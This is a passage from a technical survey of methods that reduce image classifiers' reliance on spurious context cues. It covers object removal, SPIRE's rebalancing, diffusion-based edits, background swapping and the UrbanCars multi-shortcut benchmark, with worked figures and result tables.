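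*AIM* also reports that smaller masks work better for ConvNeXt-tiny on the 95% version. In the shallower of two designs, which has masks at two stages instead of three, lowering the target mask size from 40% of positions to 10% raised worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 94.0%. Even with the loosest target, accuracy was far above the 79.6% that the network reached without AIM in this experiment, so most of the improvement does not depend on a very small mask.

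The masks show which grid positions the classifier uses. The paper argues that they directly reveal the basis of each decision, but, as with Grad-CAM, a position over the bird may still contain evidence from the water. The attribution maps do not show whether this happens. With a perfect link and one of the AIM settings, ConvNeXt-tiny's worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the share of attribution on the bird stayed at 57.2%.

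### What labels alone cannot decide

When the shortcut matches the label in every training picture, no method can identify the object from the pictures and labels alone. If every waterbird in Waterbirds appeared on a water background and every landbird on a land background, the training data for classifying birds and for classifying backgrounds would be identical. A given training procedure would therefore produce the same classifier for both tasks, and that classifier would get one of them wrong on a picture of a waterbird in a forest.

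AIM's success with ConvNeXt-tiny must therefore depend on something besides the labels. All three of AIM's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made birds easier to recognise, but the ResNets gained much less, so the network's design or the details of its training must also matter. The preference for the object seen with birds may not hold on a new dataset.

A few exceptions to the shortcut make the problem easier, but group labels still help greatly in choosing the settings. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list CelebA results for two other methods that train without group labels. With group labels in the validation set, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, reached 77.2%. Without those labels, they reached 40.6% and 24.4%, both below the 47.2% for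 standard training. MaskTune reached 78.0% without group labels in training or validation.

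## Removing objects from training images

Someone preparing a training set can use object masks to remove a person or a tennis racket from a picture, creating combinations that are rare in the original photographs.

Shetty and colleagues also trained a classifier on the kind of edited pictures they had used to measure how much classifiers depend on context objects. The classifier gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, so a picture can have several labels. They cut out one object, inpaint the hole and drop that object's label, but keep the other labels. A picture of a keyboard and a monitor can become a keyboard alone, labelled "keyboard", or a monitor alone, labelled "monitor". From the first version, the network learns to recognise a keyboard without its usual context, and from the second it learns that a monitor doesn't imply a keyboard. As in their tests,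 they don't remove objects that cover more than 30% of the picture. The network trains on the original and edited pictures together.

### Random removal and a ranking loss

The simpler variant removes one object from each picture, chosen at random with equal probability, and uses the ordinary classification loss.

The other variant also trains the network to rank the edited pictures correctly. For randomly chosen pictures in each batch, it makes every possible single removal and adds a weighted hinge loss, which is zero whenever the ranking is right:

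$$L_h(I) = \sum_{c \in I}\max\Big[0,\; S_c(I-c) - \min_{c' \neq c} S_c(I-c')\Big]$$

The notation is the same as in the formula for $V^{\min}$. In the earlier keyboard example, the score is 3 with the keyboard removed, and the lowest score with another object removed is 1, so the keyboard's term in the loss is 3 − 1 = 2. This term falls to zero once the picture passes the $V^{\min}$ test.

Shetty and colleagues trained on all their COCO pictures and, separately, on only those with at least two kinds of object, so that the network never saw an object alone. They also tested on UnRel, using 1,071 natural photographs of objects in unusual situations. The table's precision columns give average precision, averaged over classes.

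| Training pictures | Method | Precision, COCO | Precision, single objects | $V^{\min}$ | $V^{\text{mean}}$ | Precision, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | 0.60 | 0.62 | 34% | 24% | 0.50 |
| All | Random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 32% | 22% | 0.54 |
| All | Ranking loss | 0.60 | 0.63 | 25% | 14% | 0.52 |
| Several objects | Standard | 0.56 | 0.58 | 34% | 24% | 0.46 |
| Several objects | Random removal | 0.58 | 0.60 | 31% | 21% | 0.49 |
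| Several objects | Ranking loss | 0.58 | 0.60 | 27% | 15% | 0.51 |

The ranking loss reduces the violation rates most, with $V^{\min}$ for the computer mouse falling from 95% to 36%. But the loss directly optimises this measure, and the same inpainting model produces the training and test edits. UnRel is a fairer test because its pictures are unedited. On UnRel, random removal did better after training on all the pictures, while the ranking loss did better after training on pictures with several objects. A large fall in $V^{\min}$ is therefore a poor guide to the gain on natural photographs. However, the two variants differ by only 0.02 on UnRel, and the study's table omits the variation between training runs.

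The choice of object mattered more when Shetty and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a scene. Removing objects at random lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.377 to 0.320, because it often removed beds, sofas or mountains. Removing small objects more often raised the overlap to 0.379. The best version reached 0.385 by favouring the removal of objects that the network already labelled well and penalising the network for still predicting the removed object in the hole. On natural street scenes without cars, this version raised the overlap for sidewalks from 0.40 to 0.46 and for roads from 0.68 to 0.72.

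How well the holes are filled seems to matter less than which objects are removed. When Shetty and colleagues favoured removing small objects but left the holes unfilled, the overlap was 0.375, only slightly below the 0.379 with inpainting.

### Why random removal leaves a correlation

Plumb and colleagues argue that random removal is poorly targeted because it ignores how often two objects appear together. Their method, SPIRE ("spurious pattern identification and repair"), uses counts of how often the objects appear together to choose its edits.

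For example, a training set might have 200 pictures: 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. Random removal makes one edited copy of every picture that contains either object. Of the 90 copies of pictures with both, about 45 lose the person and 45 lose the racket. The 20 copies of pictures with one object lose that object, so they show neither.

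| Content | Original | With random removal | With SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

In the original set, 90% of the pictures with a person contain a racket, compared with 10% of those without a person. After random removal, the shares are 62% and 33%. The person is a weaker clue to the racket than before, but a network can still reduce its loss by using it.

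Random removal works less well when the two objects usually appear apart. Suppose 10 images contain both objects, 90 contain only the first, 90 contain only the second, and 10 contain neither. Adding the edited copies changes these counts to 10, 95, 95 and 190. The group with both objects can't grow, because removing something never creates an image with both. Only 5 of the 190 edited copies contain a racket, so the network can use any visible trace of editing as a sign that there is probably no racket.

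### The balanced distribution

SPIRE aims for what Plumb and colleagues call the balanced distribution. This distribution keeps the overall share of pictures that contain the object to be classified, and puts the context object in half of the pictures with that object and half of those without. The context object then carries no information about the label. The original correlation isn't reversed either, so treating a person as evidence against a racket doesn't help a network classify the pictures.

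The balanced distribution includes the context object in half of the pictures, even when the object is rare, so that pictures with and without it have equal weight. Dining tables, for example, appear in 10% of COCO pictures but in 76% of those with a fork, so there are about three fork pictures with a table for every one without. Using 10% in the balanced distribution would give one fork picture with a table for every nine without, and results would depend mostly on forks without tables.

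When rackets and people each appear in half of the pictures, the necessary number of edits follows from $p$, the share of pictures with a person that also contain a racket. The groups with both and with neither each make up $p/2$ of the data, and the two groups with one object each make up $(1-p)/2$. If $p$ is above one half, the racket-only group has to grow by

$$\frac{p}{2} - \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{2p-1}{2}$$

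SPIRE gets half of these pictures by removing the person from pictures with both objects, and the other half by pasting a racket into pictures with neither. Each source therefore supplies $(2p-1)/4$ from a group of size $p/2$, so the probability of making a given edit to a picture is

$$\frac{(2p-1)/4}{p/2} = \frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the probability is 0.44, or 40 pictures out of 90. The racket-only group then has 10 + 40 + 40 = 90 pictures. The person-only group grows in the same way, as rackets are removed from pictures with both and people are pasted into pictures with neither.

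These edits also balance the marks they leave across images with and without the object being classified, so that the marks don't become a new shortcut. SPIRE covers a removed object with a grey box. In this example, 40 boxes hide a person beside a racket and 40 hide a racket beside a person, so half of the boxes appear with a racket. Pasted objects, which often look out of place, are balanced in the same way.

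Removal alone could have balanced this example. Covering the person in copies of 80 of the 90 pictures with both objects, and the racket in another 80 copies, also brings every group to 90 and puts rackets in half of the pictures with boxes. The weakness of random removal is therefore in which pictures it edits.

If $p$ is below one half, SPIRE has to enlarge the groups with both objects and with neither. It pastes the missing object into pictures with one object, or removes the object that is there, each with probability $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$. The groups again become equal, but the marks now reveal the label, because every picture with a pasted object contains a racket and no picture with a grey box does. Despite this flaw, SPIRE improved accuracy on the balanced distribution in controlled tests with strong negative correlations.

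### Rare objects and labels that can't change

Most kinds of object appear in only a few per cent of COCO's images, so the full balanced distribution would require far more edited images without the object than with it. For a rare context object, the edited images in one group could outnumber the originals by more than 100 to 1.

SPIRE settles for making the object equally common with and without its context. If the two objects tend to appear together, it takes pictures with both, removes the context object from $\delta$ of them and the object to be classified from another $\delta$, where one picture can supply both kinds of edit. With $B$, $R$, $P$ and $N$ the numbers of pictures with both, only a racket, only a person and neither, $\delta$ is the smallest positive solution of

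$$\frac{B}{B+P+\delta} = \frac{R+\delta}{R+N+\delta}$$

The left side of the equation is the share of pictures with people that contain a racket, and the right side is the share of pictures without people that do. Based on COCO's rounded figures, 10,000 pictures would include 297 with both, 3 with only a racket, 5,103 with only a person and 4,597 with neither, so the shares are 5.5% and 0.07%. Solving the equation gives a $\delta$ of about 252, which makes both shares 5.3%. Half of the edited pictures contain a racket, so the grey box is again uninformative by itself.

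If the objects tend to appear apart, SPIRE pastes the context object into equal numbers of pictures with only the object to be classified and pictures with neither:

$$\frac{B+\delta}{B+P+2\delta} = \frac{R}{R+N}$$

Half of the pasted pictures contain the object to be classified, which avoids the flaw in the 200-picture case. This works only because the object is rare. Each pair of edits moves the left side towards 50%, so it can rise to 3% but cannot reach the 90% needed in the earlier example with counts of 10, 90, 90 and 10.

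For some tasks, adding or removing an object can't change the label. For example, if the classes are "runway" and "street", a runway is still a runway after an airplane is removed. For these tasks, SPIRE makes one edited copy of every picture, removing the context object (here, the airplane) if it is present and adding it if it isn't. Half of the pictures in each class then contain the context object. However, most of the grey boxes that replace removed airplanes are on runways, so a box predicts "runway" as well as an airplane did in the original set.

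### What SPIRE achieved

Plumb and colleagues tested SPIRE on the 29 pairs of COCO objects with a change rate of at least 40%. They retrained only the part of the last layer that belongs to each affected class. They tuned the number of edits for each pair to between 10% and 100% of $\delta$, so the training data did not always reach equal shares.

The table compares SPIRE with standard training in three tests. The precision columns give average precision in per cent before and after SPIRE. The last two columns show the relative change in the recall gap and the hallucination gap, which measure how much accuracy depends on whether the context object is present.

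| Task | Original distribution | Balanced distribution | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 29 pairs | 64.1 → 63.7 | 46.2 → 47.3 | −14.2% | −28.1% |
| Runway or street | 95.0 → 92.8 | 48.9 → 83.2 | −82.1% | −75.5% |
| Skin lesions with stickers | 78.3 → 78.8 | 71.0 → 76.4 | −20.5% | −39.0% |

On COCO, the average gain in balanced precision was only 1.1 points, though precision rose for 21 of the 29 pairs. The gaps shrank more than precision rose, partly because SPIRE tends to lose accuracy where the context object used to help and gain it where the object is absent. The network also improved on two other sets of unusual photographs without further training. Average precision rose from 38.9% to 41.3% on UnRel and from 20.3% to 20.7% on SpatialSense, although the second gain is smaller than the variation between runs. (These UnRel figures cover a different network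 and set of classes from those of Shetty and colleagues.)

The runway test produced a much larger gain. Plumb and colleagues used COCO's captions to collect 1,134 training pictures of runways and 12,543 of streets. Hiding the airplanes changed the prediction on 51% of the runway pictures that had them. SPIRE raised balanced precision by 34 points, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The test photographs were unedited, so recognising grey boxes could not have produced this result. The method can therefore work even when an edit mark predicts the label in training.

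The skin-lesion data has no masks for the stickers, so Plumb and colleagues divided the pictures into segments, grouped the segments by colour and labelled each of nine groups by eye as stickers or not. This method found 87% of the stickers, and 99% of what it marked was a sticker. Too few malignant lesions had stickers for a test on unedited pictures, so the researchers used edited ones, which may have made the balanced precision and the recall gap look better. The fall in the hallucination gap is firmer evidence, because benign lesions with and without stickers are both common.

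They also tried SPIRE without any masks, on rackets and people. They trained a simple linear classifier to detect people from the network's internal features, then shifted the features until that classifier predicted with certainty that a person was present or absent. This method needs only a yes-or-no label for each picture. Balanced precision rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with this method and to 80.5% with the version that edits pixels, but both gains are within the variation between runs. Shifting the features reduced the hallucination gap by 45% and the recall gap by only 9%, whereas editing pixels reduced them by 27% and 31%.

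### Reliance without a correlation

Counting objects is a good way to choose the number of edits, but it doesn't always identify the problem. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to rely on a context object. Their networks did not rely on some strongly correlated objects. They did rely on people to detect toothbrushes, though the two were almost uncorrelated, and the same was true of sheep and birds. The COCO network also used cats as evidence against ties, and cats and ties do tend to appear in different images.

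The uncorrelated pairs are a problem for SPIRE because their data are already balanced, which leaves almost nothing to correct. For toothbrushes and people, the equation for rare objects gives about one edited picture of each kind per 10,000 photographs, using COCO's rounded figures. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRE may be less effective when reliance doesn't come from a correlation in the training data.

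One possible explanation is that a person is informative only in combination with something else in the picture. For example, a person in a bathroom might make a toothbrush more likely even if people and toothbrushes are uncorrelated across the collection. Balancing two objects at a time would miss this link. Shetty and colleagues remove objects at random, regardless of how often they appear together, so their method would still produce pictures of toothbrushes without people.

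### When the edit becomes the shortcut

A more realistic filling may still leave edit marks that a network can detect, even if people overlook them. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) measured this on COCO pictures of people. They wanted to break links between a person's gender and the rest of the picture, such as the one between men and ties. They masked the people and used a text-to-image diffusion model to paint a man or a woman in the same place.

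One version of the training set kept every original photograph and added a copy with the other gender, so every setting appeared equally often with men and women. But COCO's photographs show more men than women, so most of the added copies showed women, and traces of inpainting became a clue for "woman". Another version replaced every original with one inpainted man and one inpainted woman, so the traces appeared equally often with men and women.

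To see whether networks used the traces, Hirota and colleagues inpainted a random body part, such as a hand, in the test photographs. They then measured the ratio of men to women in the networks' predictions. The true ratio was 2.3 before and after the edit.

| Training pictures | ResNet-50, ordinary test | ResNet-50, inpainted test | Swin-T, ordinary test | Swin-T, inpainted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
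| Originals | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Originals and edited copies | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Edited pictures only | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

A small edit made both networks trained on the mixed set much more likely to predict a woman. Swin-T, a type of transformer, went from predicting three men per woman to predicting more women than men. The edit hardly changed the predictions of networks trained only on edited pictures. Training only on edited pictures also slightly reduced accuracy in recognising objects. ResNet-50's average precision was 66.0% after training on edited pictures, 66.4% after training on the originals and 66.9% after training on the mixture.

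SPIRE prevents this problem when half of the edited pictures contain the object, but the mark and the context object together can still help a network predict the object. In the 200-picture example, every edited picture without a person contains a racket, and every edited picture with a person lacks one. A network could learn to predict a racket when an unedited picture contains a person or an edited picture doesn't. This rule gets 180 of the 200 originals and all 160 edited pictures right, or 94% of the total. On ordinary photographs, the network would rely on people as much as before.

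*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) states a general version of this problem as a theorem. Adding synthetic pictures to a biased dataset can balance the combined dataset, but the correlation among the real pictures remains. If a network can tell real pictures from synthetic ones, the combination of shortcut and source still predicts the label. The theorem shows that this clue exists, but not that networks use it, and SPIRE's gains on natural photographs suggest that its networks did not depend on it entirely.

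Retraining only the last layer may help here, because that layer adds up existing features and can't easily reverse the meaning of "person" when a grey box is present. When Plumb and colleagues tuned SPIRE on bottles and people, retraining the last layer gave a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 69.4% for retraining the whole network. With inpainting instead of boxes, the figures were 70.2% and 68.2%. Both differences favour retraining the last layer, as expected, but they are about as large as the variation between runs.

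Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to train the network first on a balanced set of synthetic pictures and then on the real ones, without mixing the two in either stage. They recommend combining the second stage with a correction, such as minimising the loss of the worst group, because the real pictures can reintroduce the shortcut. In tests on faces and animals with ResNet-50, this order matched or improved on the worst-group accuracy of training on the mixture. However, they generated complete pictures from text and did not test object removal.

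Another option, suggested by the approach of Hirota and colleagues, is to inpaint an unimportant patch in every picture that would otherwise stay unedited. Shetty and colleagues made similar edits as a control when testing networks that label every pixel. They flipped an object's mask from left to right and inpainted the area it then covered, so the object stayed in the picture. In their examples, the networks' labels were almost the same as for the original picture. They did not use these edits for training.

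### Removal with diffusion models

Diffusion models can fill larger and more complicated holes than earlier inpainting models, but removing one object can still make the rest of the scene implausible. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) shows skis floating after the skier was removed, and a wine glass hanging where a hand had held it.

Their alternative, DecoupleGen, generates a new picture in which the remaining objects can move:

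1. It takes a photograph with masks for the object to be classified and the context object.
2. It trains Stable Diffusion on that photograph until an invented word stands for its background.
3. It prompts the model for the object in that background, either alone or with something else in place of the usual context, such as a dog instead of a person.
4. A segmentation model checks the result, and DecoupleGen keeps only pictures that contain the object without its usual context.

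The table shows average precision for a ResNet-50 on 20 COCO object classes strongly linked to a context object. The inpainting method and the smaller version of DecoupleGen each add 18,000 images that passed the same check.

| Training | Object without usual context | Object with usual context |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.1% | 64.8% |
| Discarding pictures with both | 28.1% | 60.1% |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 25.3% | 64.8% |
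| DecoupleGen, 18,000 pictures | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| DecoupleGen, 96,000 pictures | 29.5% | 66.4% |

Inpainting gained 1.2 points on objects without their usual context, about as much as results varied between runs. Discarding the training pictures that contain both objects gained more, but lowered precision by almost 5 points where the usual context was present. DecoupleGen improved both measures. Without the check in the last step, the smaller version's precision was 25.7%, so the check accounts for nearly half of that version's gain. *DDB* (2025) also filters its diffusion edits, using attribution scores and the predictions of a normally trained network.

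These gains don't clearly show that the network relies less on context. Liang and colleagues compared the probabilities the network gives an object with and without its usual context. The ratio between them improved for only 3 of 14 pairs. It changed little for the rest because the network got better at recognising objects in both settings. The generated pictures also introduced new links, such as one between wine glasses and dining tables. Training the generator separately on each photograph is slow for a large dataset.

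Better removal tools could solve some of the problems with inpainting. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), basic diffusion inpainters often fill the hole with a random new object, which could restore the shortcut if that object is another person. Newer removal models learn from pairs of pictures with and without an object, and can also erase its visual effects, such as a shadow. Removal is also difficult when objects overlap. *ASPIRE* (2023), a method that uses picture captions to find objects to remove, reports that removing a person in one picture also removed their spectacles. If the label had been "spectacles", the edited picture would have trained the network on a wrong label.

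An edited image may look convincing and still contain detectable artifacts. Many diffusion models compress the whole image with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. Both steps leave artifacts, which can therefore appear outside the hole left by the removed object. *DinoLizer* (2025) describes detectors of generated images that are trained partly on natural photographs that have only been encoded and decoded, but are labeled as generated. Pasting the original pixels back around the hole would confine the artifacts to the edited area. Passing every training image through the same encoder and decoder would prevent those particular artifacts from distinguishing edited images from unedited ones.

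## Replacing backgrounds and treating several shortcuts at once

Removing a context object deals with one suspected shortcut at a time. Replacing the entire background affects any shortcut in it, including ones nobody has noticed, but requires a mask for the object.

### Two edits from one mask

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use each mask to make two new pictures. With $r$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{x}$ the filling, these are

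$$x_{\text{cf}} = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot\hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{f}} = r\odot x + (1-r)\odot\hat{x}$$

The counterfactual picture $x_{\text{cf}}$ keeps the background and fills in the object, so it should lose its label. The factual picture $x_{\text{f}}$ keeps both the object and the label but has a different background. With $p_y$ the probability of the original label, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \log\big(1 - p_y(x_{\text{cf}})\big) - \log p_y(x_{\text{f}})$$

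The middle term is 2.30 if a network still gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 after the bird is removed, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on the counterfactual pictures, but this worked poorly. Their final loss lowers the probability of "waterbird" on an empty lake, which, with only two classes, raises that of "landbird". The network therefore learns the reverse of the original shortcut from these pictures, which may be why they help so much when bird and background conflict.

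The fillings for a removed object were plain grey, random noise, shuffled pixels, tiles copied from the background, and inpainting. The replacements for a background were noise, shuffled pixels, another picture's background, and small changes calculated to mislead the network.

The table compares the edits with a penalty on the gradient outside the object. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, and its mismatched pictures show each object on a background from another class. The camera-trap pictures show wild animals, and the test pictures come from locations that are not in the training set. The edits fill the object's region by inpainting, or with tiles for the camera-trap pictures. They replace the background with shuffled pixels, or with noise for Waterbirds. Camera-trap results are areas under the curve, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

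| Training | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, mismatched | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0 | 47.5 | 98.4 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Object filled in | 80.5 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 70.4 |
| Background changed | 83.5 | 53.3 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 70.8 |
| Both edits | 81.2 | 54.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
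| Both edits and penalty | 81.9 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 90.6 | 73.2 |

The edits clearly beat the penalty on the two datasets with artificial backgrounds. On the camera-trap images, which are ordinary photographs, the penalty did better than either edit alone. Combining tiles with the penalty gave the best result there, 74.0, but many of these differences are within the variation between runs.

The choice of filling matters most when the edit removes the object. On mismatched Waterbirds pictures, accuracy was 85.6% with inpainting but 71.7% with shuffled pixels, which is worse than standard training. Chang and colleagues conclude that natural-looking fillings work best for this edit.

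They also measured reliance on the background more directly, by giving ImageNet-9 pictures a background from the next class and recording how much the probability of the next class rose. The rise was 10.1 points after standard training, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with inpainted objects. Combining all three methods reduced it to 6.8. Shuffled backgrounds gave the highest accuracy of any single method in the table but reduced the reliance only a little, so much of their benefit probably came from better recognition of the objects.

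Attribution maps predicted these gains poorly. A strong penalty moved about as much attribution onto the object as shuffling backgrounds did, but training with it gave only 45.9% accuracy on mismatched ImageNet-9 pictures. Across all the networks in the study, agreement between map and object explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on those pictures and 8% on mismatched Waterbirds pictures.

### Automated Background Swapping

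Noise and shuffled pixels do not look like the scenery of another class. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, paste objects onto real backgrounds instead. Their method, AutoBackSwap, needs hand-drawn masks for only a small part of the training set:

1. A person divides a few hundred pictures into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marks those that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures, about 6% of the training set, in just over four hours.
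2. A small network learns from these pictures to estimate, for every square of any picture, the probability that it contains the object.
3. Two thresholds turn these estimates into two masks. A strict mask cuts out the object with little of its background. A generous mask empties the background, because a leftover wing could lead the inpainting model to draw another bird.
4. The inpainting model AOT-GAN fills the hole in each background.
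5. During training, the method rotates, resizes and shifts an object, then pastes it onto a separately chosen background. The new picture keeps the object's label.

AutoBackSwap picks a class at random and takes the new background from that class's pictures. The two classes in Waterbirds have opposite backgrounds, so half of the new pictures of each class show water. The method doesn't need background labels. Every training picture is a composite, so the edits don't reveal the class label.

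Roder and Schweighofer tested the method with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and two computer-generated datasets, Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six settings, and Spurious Vehicles shows four types of car in four settings. In both, the test images show each class in settings where it did not appear during training. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the Spawrious column is an average calculated from the results on its six versions. Chang and colleagues' method used full masks for every training image.

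| Training | Waterbirds, with exceptions | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spawrious, average | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 9.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% | 60.7% | 9.2% |
| Worst-group loss | 82.2% | 27.6% | 66.5% | 4.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 79.6% | 87.2% |

Reweighting the training images fails when every image fits the shortcut, but editing them can create the missing combinations, such as a waterbird on land. When the Waterbirds training set had no such exceptions, a vision transformer reached 89.8% with AutoBackSwap and 45.5% with the method of Chang and colleagues, although the researchers reused the ResNet-50 settings without retuning them.

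AutoBackSwap's large lead on Waterbirds may be partly due to the test images, which, like its training images, are cut-out birds placed on new backgrounds. Chang and colleagues left swapped backgrounds out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because of this kind of similarity. On the generated datasets, where a single process produces both objects and backgrounds, the two methods perform about equally. AutoBackSwap led on four of the six Spawrious versions, but two of those leads were smaller than the variation between runs. The results are stronger evidence that a few hundred coarse masks can replace a full set than that AutoBackSwap consistently outperforms earlier methods.

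The study also tested general models that had not been trained on these datasets. CLIP averaged 84.8% on Spawrious, better than either editing method, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model instructed to ignore the background, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds.

### What a background edit assumes

A useful mask has to include enough of the object. When Roder and Schweighofer marked only the squares completely filled by the bird, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, but marking every square that contained any part of the bird did little harm. The looser mask keeps some of the original water around the bird, which still predicts the label, but this seems to have mattered little here. It might matter more if the leftover background contained a ruler or a hand.

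The quality of the inpainting was less important. Filling the holes with the background's average colour instead of using AOT-GAN lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

Background edits are also based on the assumption that the background should carry no information about the label. Where the background is a useful cue, suppressing it lowers accuracy. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, combining both edits reduced accuracy on matching Waterbirds pictures from 98.4% to 94.8%.

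Finally, a pasted object may have a visible seam or appear in an implausible place. The seams in AutoBackSwap's pictures don't reveal the label, but a network could still learn to use them to find the object, and ordinary photographs have no such seams. This risk remains largely untested because none of AutoBackSwap's three test datasets consists of ordinary photographs.

### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

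A background swap cannot remove a pacemaker or a chest drain that lies over the anatomy a doctor needs to see. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) edits such images with a diffusion model. Its method, FastDiME, adds noise to an X-ray and then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers guides the image towards "no pacemaker", while other loss terms keep it close to the original.

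The classifier needs a clean picture to give useful directions. An earlier method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to produce one. FastDiME instead estimates the clean picture $\bar{x}_t$ directly from the noisy picture $x_t$:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the original image remains at step $t$. The computation now grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically, and Weng and colleagues report a twentyfold speed-up over comparable methods.

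FastDiME also makes its own mask by comparing the estimated clean picture with the original and marking the pixels that differ. It then restores the original everywhere outside the mask. Nobody has to outline the pacemaker, but training the guiding classifier requires labels showing which X-rays contain one.

Weng and colleagues use the edited pictures to detect reliance on a shortcut, not to train the classifier. They train one classifier on each of three sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pictures with the target label contain the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the label. They then measure how much each classifier's confidence changes when FastDiME adds or removes the shortcut in test pictures. If the change is larger when the shortcut and label were more strongly linked in training, the classifiers have probably learned the shortcut. Accidental damage to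 the anatomy is a less likely explanation because all three classifiers are tested on the same edited pictures.

They apply this design to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and to rulers beside skin lesions. The same edits could in principle produce training pictures, but marks left by the editing would pose the same risk as in object removal.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

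Most of the experiments so far contain one known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when there are two. The network has to classify the car in each picture as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a pickup truck. The two shortcuts are the background, which is a town or the countryside, and what stands beside the car, which is a farm animal or an urban object such as a fire hydrant.

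In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object beside the car each match the car 95% of the time. The two links are independent, so both cues match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25% (20 pictures). In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

The table gives average accuracy, weighted as in the training set, and then how many points lower accuracy is in groups where one or both cues mislead. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels. Just Train Twice gives more weight to pictures that an early version of the network gets wrong.

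| Training | Average accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Worst-group loss, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
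| Worst-group loss, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Worst-group loss, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The trade-off is clearest when training minimises the loss of the worst group. With labels for the background only, the drop caused by a misleading background shrank from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the drop caused by a misleading object grew from 11.2 to 26.9. Labels for the object only had the opposite effect.

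This happens because the background labels divide the training set into four groups, one for each combination of car type and background, and within every group the object beside the car still matches the label 95% of the time. A network that used only that object would be right 95% of the time in all four groups, so the loss does little to make it learn the shape of the car.

Partial correction still helped on pictures where both cues are misleading. With background labels, accuracy on these pictures rose from about 28% to 40%. But accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% on pictures where only the object is misleading, which are 19 times as common in the training set.

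The network learns the two shortcuts at different speeds, which is a problem for methods that infer the shortcut from its mistakes. After one pass through the data, its predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object beside the car on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Early mistakes therefore mainly identify pictures with unusual backgrounds, and giving those pictures more weight leaves the other shortcut in place.

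Chang and colleagues' edits are a less convincing example of a trade-off. Li and colleagues count them as one because the accuracy drop from a misleading background grew, but only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. When both cues were misleading, the drop shrank by 50 points. Both shortcuts lie outside the car, so it is unclear why the edits removed one and not the other.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often naming a carton factory, while none of the validation pictures of cartons do. To test whether classifiers rely on the watermark, they added a translucent one to every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W.

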